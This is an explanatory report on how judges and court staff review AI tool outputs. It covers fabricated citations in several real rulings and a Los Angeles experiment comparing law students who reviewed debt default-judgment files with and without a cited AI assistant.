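# Human review of AI recommendations in courts: what makes reviewers catch or miss errors

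## What does it mean for a person to review a court AI tool?

Courts use several kinds of artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide cases. Some programs estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date. Others check whether a filing contains the evidence required by statute, answer questions about the law, or draft rulings. A judge, a law clerk or a research attorney (a lawyer on the court's staff who examines filings for the judges) reads the output and accepts or rejects it. This report calls that person the reviewer, and calls anything the reviewer may adopt, from a number to a full draft, a recommendation. An opposing lawyer may also spot a mistake, but the reviewer is often the only safeguard when one side never appears.

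### Four kinds of tool

Risk scores are the oldest of these tools. They estimate the chance that a person will fail to appear in court or reoffend, and judges and parole boards see them when deciding on bail, sentence or release. Two well-known American instruments are COMPAS, which a private company sells, and the Public Safety Assessment, which combines nine weighted factors. Most such instruments are traditional statistical formulas without machine learning, according to *Man and Machine*, a research review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026). The judge makes the decision, and accepting a high score before trial can mean jailing someone who has not been convicted.

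A judge cannot look up whether a score is right. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a systematic review of six pretrial instruments in which a standard measure of accuracy, the area under the curve, ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. This means that when a defendant who went on to fail is paired with one who did not, the formula gives the first a higher score in roughly 64 to 73 of every 100 such pairs, compared with 50 by chance. If the judge detains the defendant, nobody learns what that defendant would have done if released.

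When a tool checks court filings, the reviewer can read the same documents. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) describe one such tool, which they designed with judges and research attorneys in Los Angeles and tested with law students. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff because the defendant never answered the lawsuit. This is the normal outcome in debt collection, and defendants respond in only 6% of debt cases in the Los Angeles court. The software checks the plaintiff's papers against seven legal requirements and reports whether they meet each one. Research attorneys and judges make the final decision. If they accept "satisfied" for all seven, the court orders the absent defendant to pay, and the creditor may be able to take the money from that person's wages.

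An AI legal research assistant takes a question in ordinary language and returns an answer, usually with links to statutes and cases. Samantha Jessner, a Los Angeles judge, said in an interview for Wu's *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (2026) that she asks hers for the controlling authorities in California on a subject. The reviewer may be the judge or a clerk, and whoever accepts the answer commits the court to its statement of the law. A wrong answer does damage later, when someone bases a ruling on it. By then, it may have passed through a clerk's memo that no longer shows where it came from.

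Drafting tools produce the ruling itself. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, told Wu that he sometimes has software write the ruling once he has settled the outcome. The Los Angeles court began a year-long pilot of Learned Hand, a tool for judges, in March 2026. A judge who signs a draft adopts all of it, including the account of the facts, the quotations, the citations and the reasoning. One product may do several of these jobs, so a court needs to ask what it commits to when it accepts each output.

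### How many judges use them

Nobody has a full count of the courts and judges using AI tools, because they often decide for themselves whether to adopt one and not all of them disclose it. For the federal courts, *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a Northwestern University survey. In December 2025, the researchers emailed a questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 federal judges and received 112 replies, a response rate of 22.3%. Of the judges who replied, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve named AI products in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one daily or weekly.

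The 60% figure is uncertain. Later in the same questionnaire, 51% of judges ticked "I don't use AI in my work", including fifteen who had already reported using a listed product, so somewhere between half and three-fifths of the respondents used AI in some way. The larger doubt concerns the 390 judges who did not reply. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of about nine points, but that covers only random sampling error. Judges who like AI may have been more willing to answer, or less. If none of the 390 used any of the products, the true share in the sample would be about 14%. That assumption is extreme, but the replies alone cannot rule out a figure well below 60%.

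Legal research was the most common use, reported by 30% of judges, followed by reviewing documents at 15.5%. Only 1.8% reported using AI to draft orders, opinions or other case documents. Judges reported more research use by their clerks and staff (39.8%), though some admitted that they did not know what their staff did with AI. Almost half of the judges (45.5%) said that court administrators had provided no AI training.

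The survey did not include risk scores among the products it listed. It also left out state courts, where most American judges sit. The company behind Learned Hand told Wu that trial courts in ten states and the Michigan Supreme Court use its software.

### Language models and retrieval

AI research assistants, drafting tools and the newer filing checkers run on language models, which are programs that have learned from vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. A model builds its answer a fragment at a time. Whatever it has learned about the law is stored in billions of numerical settings, and it has no internal collection of law reports to consult. It can therefore produce a perfectly formatted citation, with a case name, volume and page number, for a case that never existed, because the text resembles real citations. Such fabrications are usually called hallucinations.

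Developers of legal tools try to prevent them with retrieval-augmented generation. When a judge types a question, the software first searches a collection of documents, such as a database of published cases or the filings in one lawsuit. It then copies the most relevant passages into the model's input, next to the question. The model writes its answer from those passages, and the software links the answer to them. The cited source is the page, quotation, statute or case that the tool offers as support. Worledge and colleagues had their tool pick out and verify quotations before it wrote any explanation, because earlier research had found fewer unsupported claims with that order.

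Retrieval makes invented cases less likely, but it does less to prevent other errors, because the search can miss the relevant page and the model can misdescribe a page the search does find. Jaitley and colleagues likewise say that access to real cases helps specialist legal products avoid fake ones, but that wrong summaries of what real cases decided are harder to eliminate.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures what a model does when it has no answer to give, using a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields, including law. The firm reports a "hallucination rate" for each model. In November 2026, the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence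 Index*, 2026). Three weeks earlier, the firm reported 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

A rate of 59% does not mean that the model gets 59% of questions wrong. The definition in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* is wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, a group that also includes partial answers and refusals. Questions the model answered correctly drop out of the sum. To get back to an ordinary error rate:

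share of all questions answered wrongly = hallucination rate × (1 − share answered correctly)

Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 42%, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5's net score of 48 from the firm (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) implies that it got about 17% of all questions wrong, a third of the headline figure.

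Even the corrected numbers do not predict how often a court tool will err. The test measures what a model can recall unaided, on questions chosen to be hard, while a court tool with retrieval has documents to work from. The hallucination rate is most relevant when the search finds nothing useful and the model can either say so or answer anyway. Leading models' hallucination rates differ by a factor of more than ten, so a court has good reason to ask which model its vendor uses.

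### One debt file, four errors

In an imaginary case, a debt buyer (a company that buys unpaid accounts from lenders) sues a cardholder on 3 March 2025, and the cardholder does not answer. The file is 55 pages long, about the average in the Los Angeles sample. The complaint gives 14 June 2021 as the date of the last payment.

That date matters in California because a debt buyer has four years from the last payment to sue. The buyer must state the date of default or of the last payment, according to Justia's *2020 California Code* (2020). It must also prove the required facts with documents authenticated by a sworn declaration, a rule that California Courts (2017) traced to an act in force since 2014. If the papers don't meet these requirements, the court "shall not enter a default judgment" under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*.

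Suppose the tool marks the last payment date as proved, citing a card statement on page 31, and is wrong. The reviewer's job depends heavily on what kind of error it made.

The tool may invent a source. For example, page 31 may hold no card statement, or the words the tool quotes may appear nowhere in the file. Anyone who opens the cited page will see the problem in seconds. In legal research, the equivalent is citing a fake case. One judge in the Northwestern survey described a clerk who, out of curiosity, had AI write a memo on a question she had already researched, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake.

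A source can exist and still not support the claim. Page 31 does contain a card statement with an entry dated 14 June 2021, but the entry records a late fee. The reviewer has to read the entry to check whether it shows a payment, because opening the page only confirms that the statement is there.

Errors are harder to catch when the tool has missed evidence. In this version of the case, page 31 does show a payment on 14 June, but page 47, a scanned account history, shows that the bank returned it unpaid and that the last payment to clear arrived on 2 February 2021. The four-year period therefore ended on 2 February 2025, a month before the company sued, and the court should refuse the judgment. Everything the tool cited is accurate, so a reviewer who checks only the citation will become more confident in a wrong answer. The reviewer would find the error only by searching the rest of the file.

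Finally, the tool may draw a wrong conclusion from correct facts. The payment is genuine, it cleared, and no other page contradicts it. The tool correctly reports that the company attached the statement to its complaint and that no sworn declaration covers it, but still marks the date as proved. To catch this error, the reviewer needs to know the rule on unsworn attachments, because every fact in the tool's explanation is correct.

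Errors can also favour the debtor. If the software misses a valid record and marks the date as unproved, a reviewer who agrees will delay a sound claim.

### Measuring the review

Now let one research attorney work through 100 files in which the tool has marked the last payment date as proved. The numbers are made up. The tool is right in 90 files and wrong in 10, and she responds like this:

| | She accepts | She rejects |
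|---|---|---|
| Tool is right (90 files) | 81 | 9 |
| Tool is wrong (10 files) | 4 | 6 |

Her catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that she rejects or corrects, which is six out of ten, or 60%. Each of the nine correct recommendations that she rejects is a false override. Her override rate is the share of all recommendations that she rejects, which is 15 out of 100, or 15%. A court can count overrides easily, but the count is a poor measure of review quality. A colleague who rejected 15 correct recommendations and accepted all ten wrong ones would also have an override rate of 15%, but a catch rate of zero.

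She accepted four wrong findings. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong recommendation in a case the reviewer would have judged correctly alone. Suppose that without the tool she would have read each file in full and found the returned payment in three of the four. Those three acceptances are over-reliance. She would have missed the problem in the fourth file anyway, so the tool did not cause that mistake.

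Under-reliance means rejecting a correct recommendation and deciding wrongly as a result. Suppose that in five of her nine false overrides she searches the file, finds the proof herself and reaches the right answer, though she loses some time. The other four are under-reliance, because she advises the judge to refuse a judgment the company was entitled to.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, is a possible cause of over-reliance, but the table cannot show whether it affected the attorney's decision. She may have trusted the tool too much, or she may have had too many files to check each one carefully, and these problems need different remedies.

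Filling in such a table requires knowing which recommendations were wrong, and a court's daily records do not contain that. Researchers can use a reference answer, which is the answer they treat as correct, usually after several independent experts agree on it. They can instead add a known mistake, called a planted error, to the test material and see who finds it. Reference answers also contain some errors. Worledge and colleagues asked trained law students to apply written guidelines to real Los Angeles files. Two independent readings agreed on the last-payment requirement 88% of the time, so the team added a third reading and took the majority view.

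Over-reliance is even harder to measure, because the same attorney can't read a file for the first time both with and without the tool. The practical substitute is to compare aided reviewers, who see the tool's recommendations, with unaided reviewers, who do the same task without them.

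## How have AI errors got past judges and their staff?

A few AI errors become public because a lawyer, a reporter or a higher court spots them in a ruling a judge has already issued. Five rulings issued between late 2023 and August 2025 are documented well enough to trace the error from its source to its discovery. The AI text came from the judge or the judge's staff in four of them, and apparently from a lawyer in the fifth.

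### The Mississippi restraining order

In June 2025, a group of teachers, professors, students, parents and organisations sued to block House Bill 1193, a Mississippi law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. On 20 July, Henry Wingate, a federal district judge in Jackson, issued a temporary restraining order that stopped the state from enforcing the law.

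The order listed as plaintiffs eleven people and organisations that had never been parties to the lawsuit, according to Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*. They included the Mississippi Library Association and the Black Student Union at Jackson State University, as Arrington (2026) reported in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*. Both would be believable plaintiffs in a DEI case. The order also attributed to the statute four phrases, including "critical race theory", that do not appear in it. It stated without evidence that three institutions had already cancelled DEI programming because of the law, and it cited declarations (signed statements of evidence) from four people who do not appear in the record.

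The state's lawyers found the errors within two days. On 22 July they asked Wingate to clarify the order, and the plaintiffs did not object. On 23 July the court removed the order from the public docket and posted a corrected version, backdated to 20 July.

The corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 federal appeals court decision. The newspaper Mississippi Today questioned the citation on 28 July. The Volokh Conspiracy, a law professors' blog, covered the newspaper's story in *Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025) and said that no case with that name or at that citation appears to exist.

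ABA Journal's *After second federal judge withdraws error-riddled ruling, litigants seek explanation* reports that the state's motions complained of wrong parties and allegations, the four missing declarations and language absent from the statute, but it does not mention a complaint about a fake case. Whoever corrected the order seems to have fixed the errors the state had pointed out without checking the rest.

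The state also asked the court to put both versions on the docket. Wingate refused on 1 August. He called the errors clerical and wrote that "no further explanation is warranted", as quoted in ABA Journal's *'No further explanation is warranted' for TRO opinion with made-up allegations*. An explanation came only after Senator Charles Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked him in a letter on 6 October whether AI had played a part.

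In a letter of 21 October, Wingate (2025) confirmed that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to "synthesize publicly available information on the docket". The order got that information wrong. He wrote that drafts in his chambers normally go through several levels of review, including software that checks citations. This one was an early draft that went onto the docket before any of that review.

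Wingate's explanation accounts for only the first order. By the time the corrected version came out, the state's lawyers had already warned the court that the text was unreliable. Either the new version went through the normal review, which missed a case that a simple database search would have exposed, or the chambers skipped the review twice in four days. Wingate did not mention *Cousins* in his letter.

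He did describe two new safeguards. A second law clerk now reviews every draft independently, and staff print each cited case from Westlaw, a legal database, and attach it to the final draft. The printing rule should prevent another error like *Cousins*, because staff cannot print a case that does not exist. It would not have caught the eleven false plaintiffs or the four missing declarants, because a reviewer can check those only against the court's own file.

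By the time the case reached the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Mississippi, Wingate had entered a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting block on the law. On 22 October 2026 the appeals court vacated the injunction and ordered the district's chief judge to give the case to someone else. Judge Jerry Smith wrote of "extraordinarily grave errors" and, as Arrington reported, called the proceedings "a botch job, to say the least". The majority based its decision on both the fabrications and its finding that Wingate had misread Supreme Court precedent. A third judge, Catharina Haynes, joined only the paragraph that vacated the injunction and reassigned the case. The court did not decide whether the law is constitutional, and it imposed no sanction.

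### A draft that went out in New Jersey

On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the company's lawyer wrote to him about errors in the opinion, in a letter partly reproduced in the Volokh Conspiracy's *Federal Judge Withdraws Opinion* (2025). In three of the cited cases, the court had granted a motion to dismiss, but the opinion reported a denial. The opinion also attributed numerous quotations to decisions that do not contain them. It attributed other made-up quotations to the defendants, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*.

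A text search would expose a false quotation, but the reversed outcomes are harder to catch because the cases are real and someone has to read each one to see how it ended.

The opinion stood for 23 days before Neals withdrew it. By then, lawyers in another securities case in the same district were already arguing about its errors.

Neals (2025) gave his account on 20 October, also in reply to Grassley. A law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without telling anyone. Chambers policy prohibited this, but Neals had communicated the policy only orally. As in Mississippi, an early draft reached the docket by mistake, before the normal review. The ban may even have made the draft look safer than it was, because colleagues who assume nobody has used AI have no particular reason to look for invented quotations.

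In a replacement opinion of 19 August, Neals (2025) again refused to dismiss the lawsuit, so the errors did not change the decision. A footnote acknowledged the withdrawn draft.

Both American judges blamed the release of an unreviewed draft, but neither said whether he had read it himself before it went out. Their letters, dated one day apart, share several sentences almost word for word, including the description of the normal review, so they are weaker evidence of what each office usually did than two independent accounts would be.

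### Fake cases in a lawyer's draft

In the Georgia case, Nimat Shahid's husband obtained a divorce in July 2022 after serving her by publication, a form of public notice for defendants whose whereabouts are unknown. Shahid, who had moved to Texas, asked the trial court in October 2023 to reopen the case, arguing that he had not tried hard enough to find her. His lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response citing cases that do not exist. The trial court rejected Shahid's request in an order that relied on two of them.

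Watkins (2025), writing for the Court of Appeals of Georgia in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that Lynch had apparently written that order too. American trial judges often ask the winning side's lawyer to draft the order for them to sign. A judge reviewing such a draft has the same task as one reviewing an AI draft, except that the lawyer who wrote it has a client who benefits from the result. These errors came in with a party's papers, so a rule about which AI tools court staff may use would not have stopped them.

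The fake cases got past the judge twice, first in Lynch's response and then in the order. Shahid pointed them out when she applied for permission to appeal. In *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024), the Court of Appeals of Georgia granted that permission on 18 July 2024. The order stood until 30 June 2025, when the court vacated it, ordered a new hearing and fined Lynch $2,500, the most it could impose. The court could only speculate that AI was involved, and it made no finding about who or what had put the fake cases into the order. Lynch's brief on appeal does suggest AI was involved, since 11 of its 15 citations were invented or irrelevant to the point they were cited for.

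The type of error also helped Shahid. She had not supplied a transcript of the trial court hearing, and without one a Georgia appeals court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. The fake cases overcame that presumption because anyone could see the defect in the order itself. If the order had cited real cases but misdescribed the evidence from the hearing, she would probably have lost.

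### India and Argentina

A junior civil judge in Vijayawada, in southern India, used an AI tool and was the only person who reviewed its output. The case was a land dispute in which a court-appointed lawyer had inspected the land and filed a report. On 19 August 2025 the judge rejected the defendants' objections to that report, citing four earlier decisions that do not exist. One of the citations, as the higher courts reproduce it, is dated 1071.

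The defendants took this to the High Court of Andhra Pradesh, which asked the trial judge for an explanation on 26 September. She replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and had believed the references were genuine. Tilhari recorded in *Civil Revision Petition No:2487 of 2025* that she tried to look the cases up only after the High Court's request and could not find them, a check she could have made before issuing the order.

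Justice Tilhari upheld the order in January 2026, reasoning that nonexistent citations are not enough to overturn a decision if the judge applied the right legal principle correctly. The Supreme Court of India took a harsher view on 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani & Anr. versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao & Anr* (2026). Two justices said that relying on fake judgments "would be a misconduct" and not a mere error in decision-making. They told the trial court not to proceed on the basis of the land report in the meantime.

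Tilhari looked at whether the result was right, while the Supreme Court looked at how the judge had reached it. The Supreme Court's approach is the useful one for measuring human review, because a reviewer who accepts four invented cases has missed an error even if the ruling is correct.

In a news report, *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments*, Shrivastava (2026) wrote that a litigant had cited the fake cases, which would make this case resemble Georgia's. The trial judge's own report, which the High Court accepted, gives a different origin and is better evidence.

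In the Argentine case, a judge in Esquel, Chubut province, sentenced a man on 4 June 2025 to two and a half years in prison for robbery. Just above the part of the ruling on the defence's objections to the evidence, he forgot to delete a line in Spanish that translates as "Here is point IV, re-edited, without citations and ready to copy and paste". The appeal judges noticed the line while examining his reasons and concluded that he had used a generative AI assistant, as they explained on 15 October in Cámara en lo Penal de Esquel's *Provincia del Chubut c/ P.R.A* (2025).

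According to a later ruling of the Poder Judicial del Chubut, the conviction was annulled and prosecutors then took the matter to the provincial high court. The case went to another judge and the high court opened an ethics investigation, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1257*.

The leftover line shows that nobody proofread the page carefully, though it doesn't prove that the reasoning beneath it was wrong. The page dealt with an important question, whether the court could use the camera footage and the expert comparison that tied the defendant to the robbery. The defence lawyer had attacked this part of the ruling in writing and at a hearing, and the prosecution had defended it, but neither side mentioned the line.

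### Which check failed

| Ruling | Source of the AI text | Who reported the error | Time after the ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mississippi, first order | Law clerk | Opposing lawyers | 2 days |
| Mississippi, corrected order | Apparently left over from the first order | Newspaper | 5 days |
| New Jersey | Intern | Opposing lawyer | 22 days |
| Georgia | Winning side's lawyer (AI suspected) | Losing party | Unknown |
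| India | Judge | Losing parties | At most 38 days |
| Argentina | Judge | Appeal judges | About 4 months |

If the American judges' accounts are right, nobody reviewed the first Mississippi order or the New Jersey opinion before release. The two cases then show that an office can have several levels of review and still have no step to stop an unreviewed draft from reaching the docket. They are not evidence of how well reviewers catch errors.

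The Indian judge considered the AI output and decided that the four cases were relevant to her ruling, but she never opened them. Something similar probably happened in Georgia, although the trial judge there may have signed Lynch's draft without thinking about the citations at all. Either way, the reviewer treated a well-formed citation as proof that a case existed.

The corrected Mississippi order is the most worrying of the six, because the court knew by then that the draft was bad. An opponent's complaint covers only some of the errors in a document, usually those that hurt the opponent's side. A reviewer who finds one invented quotation in a draft should assume that every other statement from the same source needs checking too.

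Nearly all of these errors were easy to catch. Anyone could have compared the list of plaintiffs with the complaint or typed a case name into a database, and the Indian judge's failed search shows how quickly such a check can expose the problem. Only the reversed outcomes in New Jersey required closer reading. The cases are good evidence that judges and their staff sometimes do not check for errors, but they provide little evidence about which errors reviewers miss when they do check.

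### The errors nobody reports

A public failure has to pass two filters. The reviewer must miss the error, and someone else must then find it:

known failures = errors in AI output × (1 − catch rate) × share of missed errors that someone finds later

Suppose two courts each receive 100 wrong recommendations. In the first, reviewers catch 96 and outsiders find the other four. In the second, reviewers catch only 60 and outsiders find four of the remaining 40. Four errors make the news in each court, but the second court's reviewers missed ten times as many, and 36 of its faulty rulings remain in force without anyone knowing.

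Dockets also don't record successful reviews, such as when a clerk deletes a fake case from a draft. The clerk's memo full of fake cases in the Northwestern survey is known only because a judge mentioned it to researchers. Nobody can work out a catch rate from published failures, however many there are, because the record omits both the errors that reviewers caught and the misses that nobody has discovered.

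Counting detected errors over time can also mislead. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on review capacity, Naito (2026) argues that when the volume of AI output outgrows the time available to check it, reviewers detect a smaller share of the errors, while institutions respond only to the errors they see. For example, a court that handles 1,000 AI-assisted drafts containing 20 errors and detects half of the errors will catch ten and miss ten. If the number of drafts doubles at the same error rate and the detection rate falls to a quarter, the court will still catch ten errors but miss 30.

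Some errors are also much more likely than others to be noticed and blamed on AI. A nonexistent case or a leftover chatbot sentence looks like a machine's work. If a tool overlooks a page of evidence or applies the wrong rule to correct facts, the ruling looks like an ordinary judicial mistake, and an appeals court may reverse it without anyone asking how the judge wrote it. Fake citations may therefore be prominent in these cases because they are easy to recognise, rather than because they are common among the errors that reviewers miss.

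Even when a ruling looks suspicious, it is often unclear whether AI was used. Before Wingate's admission, Ben Cooper, a law professor who studies AI, said in a story on News From The States that it might be virtually impossible to know whether the judge's staff had used it. In 2026 the Delhi High Court suspected that a district judge had used AI software for a ruling, but said it could not tell without further examination. Wingate and Neals gave their explanations only after a senator requested them by letter, and most trial judges will never receive such a request.

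Evidence of the errors can also disappear. Both judges removed the faulty text from public view, saying they did not want anyone to cite it. In the Mississippi case, the Fifth Circuit called itself "lucky" that the state had attached a copy of the original order to a later motion. Without that copy, a researcher searching the docket for Wingate's order of 20 July would have found only the corrected version.

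The largest gap in catching these errors is in cases with no opponent. Except in Argentina and in the newspaper's discovery in Mississippi, the losing side exposed the errors, and there is no sign that the winning side reported any of them. Losing parties have a reason to read a ruling closely, and in Mississippi and New Jersey they also had experienced lawyers to do it. Most debt cases in Los Angeles have no such reader, because the defendant never responds. The creditor's lawyer may be the only person outside the court who reads the judgment, and has no reason to complain about a mistake that favours the creditor. The debtor may first hear of the judgment when money is taken from their pay. Shahid came back to court 15 months after her divorce, found a way to challenge it and won a new hearing, but few people who lose a debt case by default can pay for an appeal.

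## Do reviewers given cited AI recommendations catch more defects than reviewers working alone?

In the Los Angeles default judgment study, the most direct evidence on this question, Worledge and colleagues gave one group of law students an AI tool's recommendations with links to the supporting pages, while a second group reviewed the same debt files alone. The aided students worked faster and made a little over half as many errors, but most of that difference came from rejecting fewer valid claims. They caught 75 of the 89 real defects, only eight more than the students working alone.

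### The problem in Los Angeles

*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, May 2026), an earlier version of the study, reports that the court's staff receive up to 30,000 requests a year for default judgment in debt cases. A research attorney has about four minutes for each request, which the team estimated from the weekly number of requests and the attorney hours set aside for them.

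To see how well this review works, the team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, the court should have refused, for example because the company sued too late or left out an essential document. In 10%, the amount the company requested did not match its complaint, and the court should have awarded less. In 32%, the court should have made the company correct its papers first.

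If the 4% rate held for all 30,000 requests, the court would enter about 1,200 judgments a year that it should have refused. This figure is rough because, with only 188 cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%, and because the audit covered only lawsuits by debt buyers.

The court's errors are mostly failures to reject defective requests. In a random sample of 92 cases where companies had requested judgment, it rejected none on the grounds the team audited, although six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. To fix this, a tool has to make reviewers reject more requests.

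### How the tool checks a file

In April 2025, Stanford and the court proposed an AI assistant that would check case documents against the statutory requirements, according to LawNext's *Stanford and L.A. Superior Court Unveil Blueprint for Court Modernization* (2025). The version in the experiment covers seven requirements for debt buyers:

| Requirement | What the papers must show |
|---|---|
| Last payment date | The complaint gives the date, evidence in a sworn declaration supports it, and the company sued within four years |
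| Charge-off balance | The complaint gives the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports it |
| Debtor's address | The complaint gives the debtor's name and last known address, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports them |
| Chain of title | The complaint names every company that has bought the debt since the write-off, and evidence in a sworn declaration supports the list |
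| Agreement to the debt | The complaint includes a contract, or a monthly statement recording a purchase, payment or balance transfer |
| Sworn declaration | Someone with personal knowledge of the business records has signed a declaration under penalty of perjury |
| Amount requested | The company asks for no more than it demanded in the complaint |

The tool splits these into smaller questions, such as whether the complaint states a last payment date at all. If the answer to any of them is no, the whole requirement fails. Each question goes through the same steps:

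1. Software turns the scanned pages into text and keeps the layout of tables and headings.
2. It stores each page separately, then searches for the pages closest in meaning to the question. Depending on the requirement, it retrieves four pages or ten.
3. A language model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, picks out the quotations and tables it needs from those pages.
4. The software looks for each quotation in the original file. If it finds a match, it replaces the model's wording with the exact text from the file. If it finds none, it discards the quotation.
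5. The model receives only the quotations and tables that survived. From these it writes "satisfied" or "not satisfied", with a short explanation that links to the pages.

The reviewer can click on a link to open the page, usually with the quoted words highlighted.

With this order, the model cannot write its conclusion first and attach sources afterwards. The fourth step should catch an invented quotation, which is the only one of the four errors in the imaginary debt file that the method is designed to stop. The model could still mistake the late fee on page 31 for a payment, and the search could still miss the returned payment on page 47. The team says the search rarely failed to retrieve the right page, but they observed this in the 20 files they used to develop the tool.

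Scanning errors can also go undetected. The software can check a quotation from a scanned page only against the text it extracted from that page, so a misread digit would pass the check. A reviewer would have to look at the page image to notice the error.

### The experiment

The team recruited 66 law students and randomly assigned them to work with or without the tool. The team argued that students were a reasonable choice because many become clerks after graduating, and the court was considering giving this work to clerks. A research attorney from the court helped design 80 minutes of training, which included real files, practice reviews and printed reference material. The two groups then went to separate rooms.

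Each student had 12 files to review. Both groups used a website that listed the requirements, linked to the court papers and counted down ten minutes for each file. The aided students also saw the tool's recommendation, explanation and quotations for every question. When time ran out, the website marked any unfinished requirement as satisfied.

Worledge and colleagues scored the students against reference answers prepared by research assistants, who spent an average of 14 minutes on each file, more than the students had. The assistants and the students worked from the same list of requirements, so a "defect" in this study means a failure to meet a requirement on that list, not necessarily that the defendant owed nothing.

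The published comparison uses 204 file reviews from each group, or 408 in all. If 66 students had each reviewed 12 files, they would have produced 792 reviews, nearly twice as many. The description of the method does not explain the difference.

### Accuracy and speed

On average, aided students agreed with the reference answer 5.3 percentage points more often than unaided students. The table also lists the accuracy of the tool's recommendations without review.

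| Requirement | Unaided reviewers | Aided reviewers | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 78% | 88% | 87% |
| Charge-off balance | 86% | 95% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 92% | 89% |
| Chain of title | 88% | 93% | 92% |
| Agreement to the debt | 95% | 98% | 96% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 99% | 98% |
| Amount requested | 90% | 91% | 93% |
| Average | 88.3% | 93.6% | 92.6% |

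The overall gain was statistically significant, and so were the gains on the last payment date, the charge-off balance and the debtor's address. Aided students made 47% to 62% fewer errors on those three requirements. Checking each requirement means finding one fact in many pages. The tool quickly finds a possible answer, which takes less work to check than to find.

Some of the remaining errors are debatable. The assistants who prepared the reference answers sometimes disagreed, most often about the last payment date, so a student who disagrees with the majority is not always wrong.

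Aided students spent 25.9% less time on each requirement, a saving of 12.8 seconds. At that rate, a file with seven requirements takes about four and a quarter minutes, compared with about five and three-quarter minutes for unaided students. Savings were smaller for requirements that involve less searching, such as the agreement to the debt, which is usually in one place, and the chain of title, which takes more reasoning. Aided students rated their confidence an average of 2.2 points higher on a 100-point scale, a difference that could be due to chance.

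Other writers describe these results in ways that sound incompatible. Karin Schwartz, a California judge, put the improvement at roughly 6% in a legal newspaper article, *Can AI reduce the work it creates?* (2026). According to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026), AI-supported review can reduce errors by 53% and time by 33%.

Schwartz's figure is the relative rise in correct answers, from 88.3% to 93.6%. The same change is a 46% drop in wrong answers, which is a larger percentage because few answers were wrong to begin with. Pew's figures come from the May version of the study, and each is the best result for a single requirement. Across all seven requirements, the results in that version were about 40% fewer errors and 26% less time.

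Pew cited the numbers in an article about courts that grant judgments without proof. Most errors in the experiment were of the opposite kind, so the numbers don't show that the tool would halve the number of judgments granted without proof.

### Which errors the tool prevented

A reviewer can accept a requirement that the papers do not meet, or reject one that they do. The accuracy figures treat these mistakes as equal. Two other measures separate them. Recall is the share of real defects that reviewers reject, and precision is the share of their rejections that concern a real defect. (Recall differs from the catch rate, which covers only cases where the tool's recommendation was wrong.)

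| Requirement | Defects | Recall, unaided | Recall, aided | Precision, unaided | Precision, aided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date | 32 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.41 | 0.57 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Amount requested | 18 | 0.61 | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| Charge-off balance | 14 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Chain of title | 6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

The other two requirements had no defects in the test files, so the experiment cannot show whether anyone would have caught one.

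Recall on the address check fell from 0.68 to 0.63, but this is a difference of one defect (unaided students caught 13 of 19 and aided students caught 12), so it is weak evidence that the tool did harm. Aided students caught two more defects than unaided students on the last payment date and one more on the charge-off balance. The only large change was on the amount requested, where unaided students caught 11 of 18 defects and aided students caught 17. Aided students also rejected more valid requests on this item (18, compared with 13), which is why their accuracy hardly changed.

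Converting the published rates back into counts gives these totals for all seven requirements:

| | Unaided reviewers | Aided reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Defects caught, out of 89 | 67 | 75 |
| Defects missed | 22 | 14 |
| Valid items rejected, out of 1,339 | 145 | 77 |
| All errors | 167 | 91 |

Aided students made 76 fewer errors than unaided students. They rejected 68 fewer valid items and missed eight fewer defects. Six of the eight extra catches involved the amount requested. If the tool had no effect on how many defects students caught, a gap of eight in 89 would still occur by chance about one time in seven.

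Accuracy is a particularly poor measure of how well reviewers catch defects when defects are this rare. Someone who marked every requirement as satisfied without opening a file would have caught no defects but made only 89 errors, two fewer than the aided students.

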